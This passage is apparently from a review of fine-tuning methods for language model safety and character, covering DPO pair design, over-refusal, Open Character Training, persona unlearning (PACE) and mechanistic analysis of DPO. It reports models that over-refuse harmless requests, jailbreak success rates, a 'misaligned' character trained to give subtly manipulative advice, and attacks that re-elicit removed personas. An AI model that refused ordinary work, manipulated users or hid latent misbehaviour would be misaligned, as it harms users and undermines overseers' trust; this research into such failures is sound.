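The model's own answers were the best source of good outputs in every comparison. Larger models from the same families were no better a source than GPT-4o. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general prompts, average scores on five standard tests hardly differed.

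They attribute this to the model learning to tell the two sources apart. With GPT-4o's answers as the good outputs, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the good outputs from the bad ones nearly perfectly. A model can satisfy the DPO objective on such data by learning only differences in style. Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Attack success rose again when the classifier could barely separate the pairs, probably because their labels carried little information about safety.

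Wang and colleagues could not find the feature that revealed which source an output came from. With a related dataset that paired human-chosen answers with the model's own, 51% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the two outputs, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance.

These experiments don't rule out another possible cause. In the GPT-4o pairs, nobody checked that the model's own answer was harmful. The models had already been through safety training, so many of those answers were probably refusals, and DPO would have made them less likely. The result would resemble the loss of refusals through displacement that Razin and colleagues observed. The pairs drawn from 11 models also mixed sources, but a reward model had checked both outputs, and attack success was far lower. Both causes may contribute.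 In either case, the practical advice is to take both outputs from the model being trained and confirm that the bad one is actually bad.

PT-ALIGN's safe and harmful answers are also easy to tell apart, but being easy to tell apart is not in itself a fault. Because one model wrote both kinds of answer, the most obvious difference between them is that one is harmful.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It is the main drawback of safety training, and most of the results above would not reveal it, because a model that refused everything would score very well on a test made up of harmful requests. PT-ALIGN's evaluation has no test for over-refusal, and in its helpfulness questions the model only chooses between two given answers.

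The refusals in the training data are the obvious likely cause. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, tested this by leaving refusals out. They trained four base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with normal answers, plus up to 1,000 harmful requests paired only with harmful answers, which the loss penalised. An instruction-tuned copy of each model wrote the harmful answers, and the researchers selected them using OpenAI's moderation tool.

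Lowering the probability of a harmful word can simply raise that of its synonym, so their penalty takes meaning into account. At each position in a harmful answer, let e be the embedding of the harmful token and v the average embedding of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. The penalty term is:

−|e − v|²

Every embedding has length 1. Suppose the harmful token's embedding is (1, 0), a synonym's is (0.8, 0.6) and an unrelated word's is (0, 1). Moving all the probability from the harmful token to the synonym gives a squared distance of 0.4, while moving it to the unrelated word gives 2, so training favours the unrelated word.

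The semantic penalty worked with very little data. After training with it on 100 harmful answers, Llama-7B gave 5 harmful replies to 518 test prompts. It gave 55 when the penalty was on the probability of the harmful answer itself, and 80 after fine-tuning on 100 safe answers to the same kind of request. With 1,000 examples, the count fell to zero with the semantic penalty and 14 with safe answers. This comparison doesn't test harmful and safe answers together, but it suggests that harmful examples are most useful when safety data is scarce. The ordinary instructions kept the model fluent, unlike Klein and Nabi's model, which trained on toxic text alone.

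Models trained only on harmful answers still over-refused. Lu and colleagues plotted over-refusal against safety throughout training, and these models followed the same curve as models trained only on refusals. In both cases, the safer the model became, the more harmless requests it refused. Replacing refusals with harmful examples therefore doesn't avoid over-refusal.

Lu and colleagues next tried to teach the distinction directly by adding 3,335 "contrastive samples". These are harmless prompts that contain words from the harmful ones, each with a helpful answer from the model Mixtral, so they are not pairs of good and bad outputs. Adding them made the models less safe. When the researchers raised the weight of the penalty to compensate, the models began to answer in languages other than English. Lu and colleagues blame the machine-written data, but their ordinary instructions also came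 from a language model and did not cause this problem. The larger penalty is at least as likely a cause, since a model can get far from a harmful English sentence by answering in another language.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace over-refusal to the similarity between requests. A training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. They found that harmful requests and harmless lookalikes had very similar gradients in the base model, and that SFT barely changed this. Early in safety training, the probability of refusal reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

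Their remedy, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), adds a stage before ordinary safety fine-tuning on refusals. This stage uses contrastive learning in the embedding sense, without any answers. The model reads 500 harmful requests and 250 lookalikes, and the loss pushes the two groups' hidden states apart at a middle layer, with more force on the pairs hardest to separate. Later layers stay frozen.

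The next table compares this with safety fine-tuning alone. The lookalikes come from OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts not used in training. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the DCR model's answers to general questions, where 50% would be a tie.

| Model | Lookalikes answered, without → with DCR | Safe replies to harmful prompts, without → with DCR | DCR answer preferred |
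|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 46.0% |

Simply adding the lookalikes to the fine-tuning data raised the share answered to 53% on Qwen2.5-7B and had no effect on Llama-3-8B. Separating the requests first clearly works better, but it made the two larger models' general answers slightly worse and lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%.

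A contrastive dataset could also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with a full answer as the good output and a refusal as the bad output. Neither study tried this. Unlike adding helpful answers through SFT, it would penalise over-refusal directly.

### Putting the disagreeable persona in the user

Safety data can also include a difficult character without including any bad outputs. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) made the user the unpleasant character. They started from a side effect of training assistants to be warm. Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues, a public set of sympathetic conversations, made three of their four models easier to jailbreak, and Mistral-7B's jailbreak rate rose from 59.7% to 88.3%.

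They then used conversations in which the user scores low on the personality trait of agreeableness, and so is sceptical, blunt and hard to pressure. Ordinary SFT on 1,431 of these conversations lowered the jailbreak rate on all four models. The drop was large for Llama-3.1-8B (from 94.3% to 51.3%) and Mistral-7B (to 43.3%), but only four percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and two for SmolLM3-3B.

A second experiment separated the effects of the user's and assistant's turns by having GPT-4o rewrite the same source material. Making only the users disagreeable recovered much of the safety, but the models lost the warmth the training was meant to produce. Also rewriting the assistant's replies to be warm and calm the user down kept both the safety and the warmth, probably because the training data then contained many examples of being kind to someone without giving in to them. Since the method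 doesn't push down the probability of any output, it also avoids the risk of displacement that comes with a pairwise loss.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Cheung and Yang chose low agreeableness because it did best among ten personality groups on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same jailbreak test that later produced the main result for that model. The three other models are fairer evidence, and two of them improved only slightly. Second, the study doesn't test for over-refusal, and one of its two safety measures counts any reply without a recognisable refusal as harmful, so a model that refused more requests of every kind would score better. In Cheung and Yang's example of a warm refusal, the model says it isn't sure what the user means and offers to help if they explain. Kim and Lee would probably have counted that reply as evasive.

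## Training a character against the model's ordinary answers

Character training means fine-tuning an assistant towards a chosen manner and set of values. A developer who wants an assistant to be warmer or funnier may have no particular flaw to train against, but the model's ordinary answers can serve as the bad outputs. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete run of this design in *Open Character Training*, with its code, data and trained models. Anthropic and OpenAI both do character training, but neither has disclosed its full method.

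### Writing the character and making the pairs

Each character starts as a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for the humorous character is that it isn't afraid to tease gently, as long as the teasing is respectful. Maiya and colleagues wrote eleven constitutions and revised the wording after testing early models. Most describe a manner, such as being sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant or over-apologetic. Three concern values: a "loving" character, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's welfare first, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in its advice.

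The good outputs come from a teacher model, the open Chinese model GLM 4.5 Air. Its system prompt contains the constitution and forbids any mention of it. It also gives the assistant a name and describes it as a new AI system, which made the teacher adopt the character more readily. GLM 4.5 Air writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Maiya and colleagues wrote the opening of that reasoning so that it would start by listing the character's traits. They removed the system prompt and the reasoning from the training data.

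The student, the model being trained, answers the same requests with no instructions, and these ordinary answers become the bad outputs. The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all already trained as chat models. Some requests came from LIMA, a public instruction dataset, and others were meant to bring out the character. Maiya and colleagues wrote several of these for each statement in the constitution and had Llama 3.3 70B extend the list, which greatly reduced the data needed for training.

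### Settings

Maiya and colleagues froze the student's weights and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. For each weight matrix it covers, the adapter adds the product of two thin trained matrices to the original. The rank is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and a rank-64 adapter for it has 2 × 4,096 × 64, or about 524,000, which is 3% as many.

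The student first trained on the pairs using DPO with an SFT term and a per-token KL penalty. It then trained with SFT on text about its new character.

| Setting | DPO on pairs | SFT on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each model and character | About 6 million tokens | 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 64 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Learning rate | Printed as 5⁻⁵, presumably 5 × 10⁻⁵ | The same |
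| β | 0.1 | – |
| Weight of the SFT term | 0.1 | – |

After DPO, the student wrote the introspective text itself, with the constitution back in its system prompt. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts that asked it to reflect on its character, for example in a diary entry or a letter to an earlier version of itself. Asked for a Wikipedia-style biography, the nonchalant Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The other 2,000 transcripts are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the student. In half, the copies could talk about anything, and in the other half the prompt invited them to reflect on themselves. Shorter conversations lacked creativity, and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow.

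The introspection data has no bad outputs, so only the DPO stage is contrastive. Maiya and colleagues finally merged the two adapters into one.

### What changed in the models

Models describe their own personalities unreliably, so Maiya and colleagues instead measured which traits models prefer. They gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a user's request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. They used 25,000 of these comparisons to give each trait an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess.

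Training on the loving or flourishing constitution lowered the Elo scores of traits such as arrogance, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. Elo scores are relative, so some traits had to fall as others rose, but the traits that fell most were the natural opposites of the intended ones.

The three students also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after each had trained on the loving constitution. All three had imitated the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's version of a loving assistant.

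To test how robust the characters were, Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 ordinary requests. They trained a small classifier to recognise which of the eleven characters had written each answer, and scored it with F1, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. Models given a character by a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, was robust on Llama and Gemma but not on Qwen. The fully trained models did best on average. However, some of the added instructions only asked for a neutral style, so a model that stays sarcastic in those cases is ignoring a reasonable request.

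In another test, the untrained model gave the first answer, the user replied "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The table shows the F1 scores for these continuations and how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from other methods.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognised, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
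| Character recognised, DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than with DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Introspection made the characters much more persistent. Qwen was the hardest model to change. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), who co-wrote the original paper, attributes this to Qwen's more rigidly defined personality. Lambert says that imprinting a character is easy, but that it is difficult to make the data match the developer's intentions.

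Fine-tuning doesn't always beat a prompt. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B express particular emotions. A prompt with examples produced the intended emotion in 87.3% of open-ended answers, compared with 73.5% for the best SFT run and 57.8% for the best DPO run. Their DPO data came from people's writing labelled by emotion, which is a poor substitute for a teacher model's answers in character, and they didn't test whether users could talk the model into dropping the emotion. A prompt may be enough when users have no reason to resist the character.

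Maiya and colleagues tested three of the characters on five benchmarks and report that training had little or no effect on general ability. That is true of most scores for the two benevolent characters. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and 47.4% with the loving one. The standard errors are about one point, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by more than ten points.

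### A malevolent character from the same procedure

Maiya and colleagues trained the misaligned character the same way as the others. The student's honest and helpful answers served as the bad outputs, which DPO made less likely. Llama's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 41.9% on ARC Challenge, a science test, and from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Under its constitution, the character should give plausible but misleading advice, so the scores may have fallen because the model was answering in character.

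The misaligned Llama model's malice is subtle. When a user writes that they have had enough of their husband, it suggests that people sometimes stay in marriages out of habit, asks what feels most suffocating, and offers to explore whether anything justifies carrying on. By contrast, a GPT-4o model misaligned by narrow fine-tuning recommended a hitman. Maiya and colleagues restrict access to their misaligned models because they could be misused.

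A model like this could also write bad outputs for another developer's dataset, though none of these studies has tried it. Yi and colleagues found that models prompted to play villains tend towards caricature. The misaligned Llama instead produces the subtle manipulation that a developer would most want to train against.

### Side effects on other traits

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous conference submission, tested how training a model on one constitution affects its scores under the others. It scored each of the eleven released versions of Qwen 2.5 7B under all eleven constitutions, using answers to moral dilemmas. These models, the untrained Qwen and three commercial models judged one another's answers, and a model's judgments counted for more if its own answers had scored well. The results are on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in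 the underlying score.

Training on a constitution raised the model's rating under that constitution by an average of 156 points, making the underlying score about 2.5 times the untrained model's. The sycophancy rating rose most, by 241 points. The rating for the flourishing character, which the submission calls "goodness", rose by only 15 points, and training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered it.

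The submission's explanation is that Qwen already had extensive training in being helpful, harmless and honest, so almost any change made it worse. The choice of bad outputs may also explain it, because in every pair DPO pushed the student away from an ordinary answer that was probably helpful, harmless and honest. When the same constitutions went into a system prompt, goodness fell much less and sometimes rose, so the characters themselves don't seem to be the whole cause. Nobody has separated the effect of the bad outputs from that of the teacher's answers or the introspection.

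Training for sarcasm had a worse side effect. Under the misaligned constitution, the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the untrained one, while the misaligned model scored only 115 above it. A sarcastic system prompt did not have this effect, because the judges treated its exaggerated irony as a performance. The sarcasm constitution looks harmless, and a developer who measured only sarcasm would have missed the problem. However, the result comes from a single small model, and some of the judges were models trained to mislead.

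The submission also combined three trained characters with three system prompts. The loving character was more stable than the misaligned one, at least in models of this size. A misaligned prompt barely changed the loving model, while a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's behaviour.

### Weaker characters in agent tasks

All the training data is chat, and the characters are much weaker elsewhere. A 2026 test used ten of the released characters on all three student models, leaving out the misaligned character because access to it is restricted. In chat, the test closely reproduced the published results, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94 against the original 0.86 to 0.95. It then ran the same models as agents, giving each a long system prompt, a task and a list of simulated tools to use until it sent an email. When the classifier read only the body of the email, F1 fell to between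 0.29 and 0.55.

The characters were still detectable, with scores above the 0.09 or so expected from guessing. The scores were also higher than the 0.18 to 0.26 of models with only the DPO stage, so introspection helped here too. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so some of the drop may come from its failure to recognise a nonchalant email. In a follow-up, the models drafted the email without the tools and agent instructions, and most of the lost score returned, so the agent setting explains more of the drop than the email format does.

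A weaker character is sometimes desirable, since few users want sarcasm in an email sent in their name. But if the character is meant to keep the assistant honest, a weaker one would be a serious failure, because agents can do more damage than chatbots. A developer who trains on chat should test the character wherever the model will be used.

### Ordinary answers or a negative persona

Suppose the student's ordinary reply to the café owner congratulates her, lists five factors in bullet points and recommends an accountant, while the teacher's candid reply is a short paragraph advising her to wait. Training on this pair teaches the student to be candid, but also to avoid bullet points, congratulations and perhaps recommending accountants. If the bad output is instead a flattering paragraph of the same length, as in the earlier example, flattery is almost the only thing the student can learn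 to avoid.

A simplified model shows what each design teaches. Treat an answer as its writer's habits plus some amount of the trait, with T for the teacher's habits, S for the student's and t for the trait. With a teacher's answer as the good output and an ordinary answer as the bad one, the difference is:

(T + t) − S = t + (T − S)

The student learns the trait along with every difference between its own style and the teacher's. If the teacher writes both outputs, the second one with the opposite trait, the habits cancel:

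(T + t) − (T − t) = 2t

They also cancel if the student writes both. The cancellation is less exact in real answers, and the instruction for the opposite trait can add its own side effects.

One advantage of training against ordinary answers is that the student gives them by default, so lowering their probability will change its default behaviour. An answer from a negative persona model may already be so unlikely under the plain prompt that making it even less likely changes little that users see.

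The most direct evidence comes from *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Open Character Training to the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers first used the student's answers as the bad outputs, as in the original method, and then had the teacher write both outputs. Having the teacher write both worked better. It changed the intended trait more cleanly and affected the others less, and the adapters for raising and lowering a trait changed the model in more nearly opposite directions. The researchers' summary of the work gives no figures for this comparison.

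Their finding fits the simplified model but doesn't settle the choice between ordinary and negative answers, because the new arrangement changes both who writes the bad output and what it contains. The gain could come entirely from using one author. Testing this would require comparing ordinary and negative answers from the same author, with the good outputs, requests and loss held constant. None of these studies has done that, or compared the designs for removing a flaw such as flattery rather than adding a character.

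Wang and colleagues found that models were easier to jailbreak after training on pairs of a stronger model's answers and their own. Open Character Training uses the same kind of pairs, but Maiya and colleagues did not test their models for jailbreaks.

*Personality in weight space*, an anonymous project with 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, supports the idea that contrasting pairs teach a direction. It compared the adapters' weight changes by cosine, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Adapters for opposite traits had an average cosine of −0.081 after DPO on contrasting pairs, compared with +0.123 for adapters from the introspection stage. The introspection adapters share a component that mostly shifts the model from advising the user to speaking about itself in character. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, from the same project, found that introspection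 still increased the shift in the intended trait for nine of ten Big Five adapters.

Until someone runs the missing comparison, developers have to choose according to their aim. A developer who wants to change the assistant's general manner can reasonably use ordinary answers as the bad outputs, provided the good outputs are at least as helpful and careful. For a flaw that the developer can name, a negative persona gives a narrower training signal. In that case, the same model should write both outputs, whether it is the student or the teacher.

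### Adding and subtracting characters

In *Persona Cartography*, scaling up the weight changes in an adapter strengthens its effect, multiplying them by −1 reverses it, and adding two adapters combines their traits. The paper reports this for six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, general ability was likely to suffer once the combined scale of the adapters passed about two.

A developer could therefore train an adapter to produce a bad trait and subtract it from the model. Gemma 3 27B's responses become increasingly desperate when it is given a puzzle with no solution, and one included a plea for the nightmare to stop. An adapter trained to lower neuroticism reduced these outbursts, and subtracting the adapter trained to raise neuroticism had a similar effect.

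Changing agreeableness also affected safety. A less agreeable Llama complied with more harmful requests. This does not necessarily contradict Cheung and Yang's finding that disagreeable conversations made models safer, because in their conversations the user was disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm. A more agreeable Llama resisted more jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests. Combining the agreeableness and conscientiousness adapters preserved most refusals of the harmful requests.

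Baines and colleagues also trained a control character, using a constitution that instructed the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This should have left the model's behavior unchanged, but when users wrongly told the model it had made a mistake, the control character raised the rate of needless apologies almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. The cause could be the constitution or another part of the procedure. Either way, developers need a control of this kind to distinguish the effect of a particular character from the effect of character training itself.

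### Personality statements and rewarded traits

Other methods change a model's character without any answers written in a persona. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) used 66 short statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The model has to reply that it disagrees.

The difficulty comes from latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's hidden states during training. In each step, an algorithm takes 16 rounds to find a small change to the hidden states that pushes the model towards agreeing with the statement. Four weight updates then train the model to disagree despite that change. Agreement is the bad output here, but it is used only as the attack's target, so nobody has to generate a harmful answer.

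On Qwen3-8B, Latent Personality Alignment took minutes on one graphics processor and cut the success rate of harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to nearly zero, although the training included no harmful requests. The model also refused 66% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 53% before training. Merzouk and colleagues call the two figures close, but that is about a quarter more refusals. Standard latent adversarial training, which uses thousands of harmful prompts, raised the refusal rate to 99%. Merzouk and colleagues stopped Latent Personality Alignment after 30 steps because the model's general ability declined beyond that point.

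In 2026, OpenAI reported that using reinforcement learning to reward a set of beneficial traits improved a model's behaviour well beyond the traits themselves. The training used realistic scenarios, and small amounts of it made models safer and harder to manipulate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. OpenAI presents the traits as a convenient starting point and leaves the choice of an AI system's values to wider public debate.

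This approach needs no pairs, because a score for each answer replaces the labels. There can still be something like a bad output, because algorithms such as GRPO make below-average answers less likely, and those answers come from the model's ordinary behaviour. An ordinary answer that already shows the trait scores well, so training makes it more likely, unlike in Open Character Training.

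## Whether training removes the negative persona

A model gives a bad output y one probability after a plain prompt x, P(y | x), and another when a negative instruction n comes before the prompt, P(y | n, x). The developer deletes the instruction before training, so a pairwise loss such as DPO includes P(y | x) but not P(y | n, x). The trained model may therefore stop flattering the café owner after the plain prompt but still flatter her when someone restores the instruction.

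### Default behaviour and behaviour on request

A simplified model treats the language model as a mixture of two characters, a flatterer and the ordinary Assistant:

P(y | x) = w × F(y | x) + (1 − w) × A(y | x)

F and A are each character's probability of writing y, and w is the weight of the flatterer after the plain prompt. The idea comes from the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. Training can make y less probable by lowering w, which makes the flatterer appear less often but leaves it unchanged. Training can also lower F(y | x), which changes what the flatterer would write. Lowering w is probably the easier way to reduce the loss, because it helps with every pair at once.

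An instruction to flatter raises the flatterer's odds. Suppose the flatterer's weight w is 5% on plain prompts and the instruction multiplies its odds by 10,000, raising its weight to 99.8%. Training then cuts w to 0.05%. Flattery on plain prompts is a hundred times rarer, so the training looks like a success, but with the instruction the flatterer's weight is still 83%.

Real training can also change how a model responds to the instruction. After Gallego used DPO to train models under a harmless system prompt, one model mostly stopped following an uncensored prompt too, and a misaligned prompt barely changed the loving character. Training under one prompt can affect behavior under the opposite prompt, although the loss doesn't require this.

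Released chat models flatter almost perfectly on request but resist the evil persona to varying degrees. Li and colleagues scored models from 0, where the model fully adopts a requested persona, to 100, where it shows no trace of it. For evil, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64, Qwen3.5-9B scored 83 and Gemma-4-12B scored 27. Models probably resist evil more than flattery because safety training usually includes requests for harmful behaviour, while few developers teach a model to resist a request for agreement.

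### Trying to remove a persona on purpose

Li and colleagues built PersonaUnlearnBench to test whether changing a model's weights can make a persona hard to bring out even on request. It covers six models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and five personas: flattering, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each combination of model and persona has 400 matched pairs of good and bad outputs. Unlike in ordinary contrastive fine-tuning, the instructions stay in the training data, so each bad output follows a negative prompt and each good output a positive one. The test combines 50 new questions with five newly worded pairs of instructions, giving 250 prompts for the bad persona and 250 for its opposite.

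The benchmark has four scores, each from 0 to 100:

- Target forgetting is 25 × (4 − L), where L is the average strength of the bad persona, from 0 to 4, when the prompt asks for it.
- Counterpart preservation is 25 times the average strength of the good persona when the prompt asks for that.
- Response quality measures whether answers are coherent, relevant and complete, whatever persona they show.
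- General utility is the average score on four ordinary tests of knowledge, science, arithmetic and following instructions.

On the three smaller models, Li and colleagues compared their method, PACE, with six existing unlearning methods. DPO was not among them, so the results give no direct evidence about it. The method most similar to DPO was negative preference optimization (NPO), which they combined with an SFT term on the good outputs. The table gives the target forgetting scores before training, after NPO and after PACE.

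| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3.6 / 99.5 / 100 | 0.5 / 69.0 / 79.6 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 77.9 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 / 8.8 / 93.6 | 5.2 / 90.0 / 94.2 | 7.9 / 3.6 / 75.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 / 49.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 100 | 0.0 / 21.3 / 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 / 99.9 / 100 | 21.5 / 90.3 / 100 | 33.4 / 18.9 / 100 |
| Evil | 64.1 / 23.2 / 100 | 83.4 / 100 / 97.6 | 26.9 / 82.5 / 97.8 |

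NPO nearly removed the flattering persona from Llama but made the hallucinating one slightly easier to elicit. Its effect on a persona in one model also poorly predicted its effect in another. The worst result was for the evil persona in Llama, where the score fell from 64.1 to 23.2. Training against evil answers had made the model more likely to give them on request. Every good output in the data was a full answer, so training on them may have weakened the refusals that had protected the model.

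The mixture model suggests why training only on a loss for bad outputs can leave the persona in place. A small step that raises the log probability of an output y changes the flatterer's log odds in proportion to w′ − w, where w and w′ are the flatterer's weights before and after y is seen. A step that lowers the log probability has the opposite effect. After an instruction to be rude, the rude character might have a weight of 0.95 before the answer and 0.99 after it. The difference is only 0.04, so making the answer less likely hardly changes the character's weight and mostly changes its wording.

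A shorter experiment on Llama's impolite persona fits this explanation. Li and colleagues stopped training after 30 updates and measured what share of the tokens in the original rude answers to the test questions the model still predicted correctly. NPO had cut that share from 98% to 80%, but target forgetting had risen only from 5.3 to 8.5, so the model was still being rude but with different wording.

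Two other methods scored far higher for forgetting in that experiment, but they left the model giving mostly unintelligible answers. Gradient ascent, which lowers the log probability of the bad outputs without limit, scored 73.7, and RMU, which alters the model's hidden states on the bad examples, scored 75.0. Those scores cover only the answers intelligible enough to judge, which were 19 of 250 after gradient ascent and 3 of 250 after RMU. Response quality was about 1 out of 100 for both methods.

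By the same arithmetic, DPO might do better than NPO if the developer kept the negative instruction in front of both outputs, because the starting weight w would cancel when the loss compares them. If w′ is near 0 for the good output and 0.99 for the bad one, almost the whole difference pushes against the persona. Training on such pairs would teach the model to give candid advice even when told to flatter. The benchmark does not include this design.

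### How PACE works and what it costs

PACE (persona contrastive erasure) trains on the model's hidden states instead of the probabilities of its answers. It builds on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues described in 2025. To find one, researchers average the hidden states over answers that show a trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

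Li and colleagues computed a vector for each persona from the matched pairs. They chose a layer where the vector separated negative prompts from positive ones and where subtracting it changed the model's answers. PACE then looks at the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Let s be the component of that state along the persona vector under the negative prompt, and s₀ the same component under the positive prompt in the original model. The loss is:

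max(0, s − s₀ + m) + λ(1 − c)

The margin m sets how far below s₀ the persona component has to fall. PACE computes c by removing this component from both states and taking the cosine between the remainders.

Suppose the hidden state has three numbers and the persona vector points along the first. The state is (5, 3, 4) after an instruction to flatter and (1, 0, 5) after an instruction to be candid. With m = 1, the first term of the loss is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. The remaining numbers, (3, 4) and (0, 5), have a cosine of 0.8, so with λ = 5 the second term is 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 and the loss is 6. Training lowers the first number of the flattery state to 0 and turns the other two towards those of the candid state. The model then begins its answer almost as it would after an instruction to be candid.

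PACE had the highest forgetting score of any method for four personas on all three smaller models. For the evil persona in Qwen, NPO scored slightly higher. On the three larger models, Li and colleagues trained adapters and compared them only with the unedited model. The flattering persona in Gemma-4-31B scored 52.8, and every other combination of persona and model scored between 83 and 100.

A reply can score high for forgetting and still be a poor answer. In one test, the system prompt called for flattery and the user planned to take a variable-rate mortgage on a friend's advice. The edited Llama replied that it couldn't advise this and offered to provide information, and the judge gave it 100 for forgetting. The edited Gemma called the user's conclusion "correct and well-reasoned" and still got 75.

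Average general utility on the smaller models changed by between +0.8 and −5.7 points, but scores on some individual tests fell further. Removing the impolite persona lowered Llama's score on the test of following instructions by 10.5 points and Gemma's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by 13.9 points. Removing apathy from the larger Qwen3.8-27B lowered its average from 70.0 to 58.9. Removing the hallucinating persona also lowered response quality, from 65 to 56 in Llama and from 80 to 68 in Gemma.

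Li and colleagues then attacked the edited Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 50 questions, another model wrote text to go around the question, read the reply and tried again, up to five times. When only the most flattering reply to each question was counted, the forgetting score for the flattering persona fell from 99.5 to 75.5. The score for the hallucinating persona fell from 90.5 to 70.5, while the other three stayed above 91. The attack could still partly bring out the flattering persona, but a score of 75.5 means that the most flattering replies averaged about 1 on the judge's four-point scale, which is weak flattery. Taking the worst of five replies would also lower the score somewhat even if the attacker learned nothing.

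The edit held up better in other conditions. The forgetting score for flattery was 95 both at the end of five-turn conversations and on a new set of questions and instructions. The score for the impolite persona stayed at 100 when Li and colleagues translated the prompts into four other languages. But the tests did not let the attacker write the beginning of the model's answer, and each result comes from a single training run. Nobody tested whether further fine-tuning brings the personas back.

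PACE changes how the model responds to the negative instruction. The loss does not affect the model's ability to continue a flattering text that has already begun, so Li and colleagues' word "inaccessible" describes the result better than "removed". None of the four scores measures flattery after the plain prompt, so a developer who also wants to reduce it there would need to test for that separately.

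### What DPO leaves inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the unwanted behaviour inside models after DPO. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons. When the hidden state matches a neuron's key vector, the neuron adds its value vector to the hidden state, which makes certain words more likely.

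Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's hidden states, then selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe in direction. One of these vectors promoted words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". The researchers also used the probe to steer GPT-2 into writing toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and paired these with its ordinary continuations. Training GPT-2 with DPO on about 6,000 of these pairs reduced the average toxicity of its answers to provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1.

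DPO had hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Small adjustments across many earlier neurons had shifted the hidden state so that it no longer matched the toxic neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues then made seven of those keys ten times larger, so that they matched more easily, and toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the toxic vectors and left them in place. The reversal is slightly weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the same change would probably make a model without DPO training more toxic as well.

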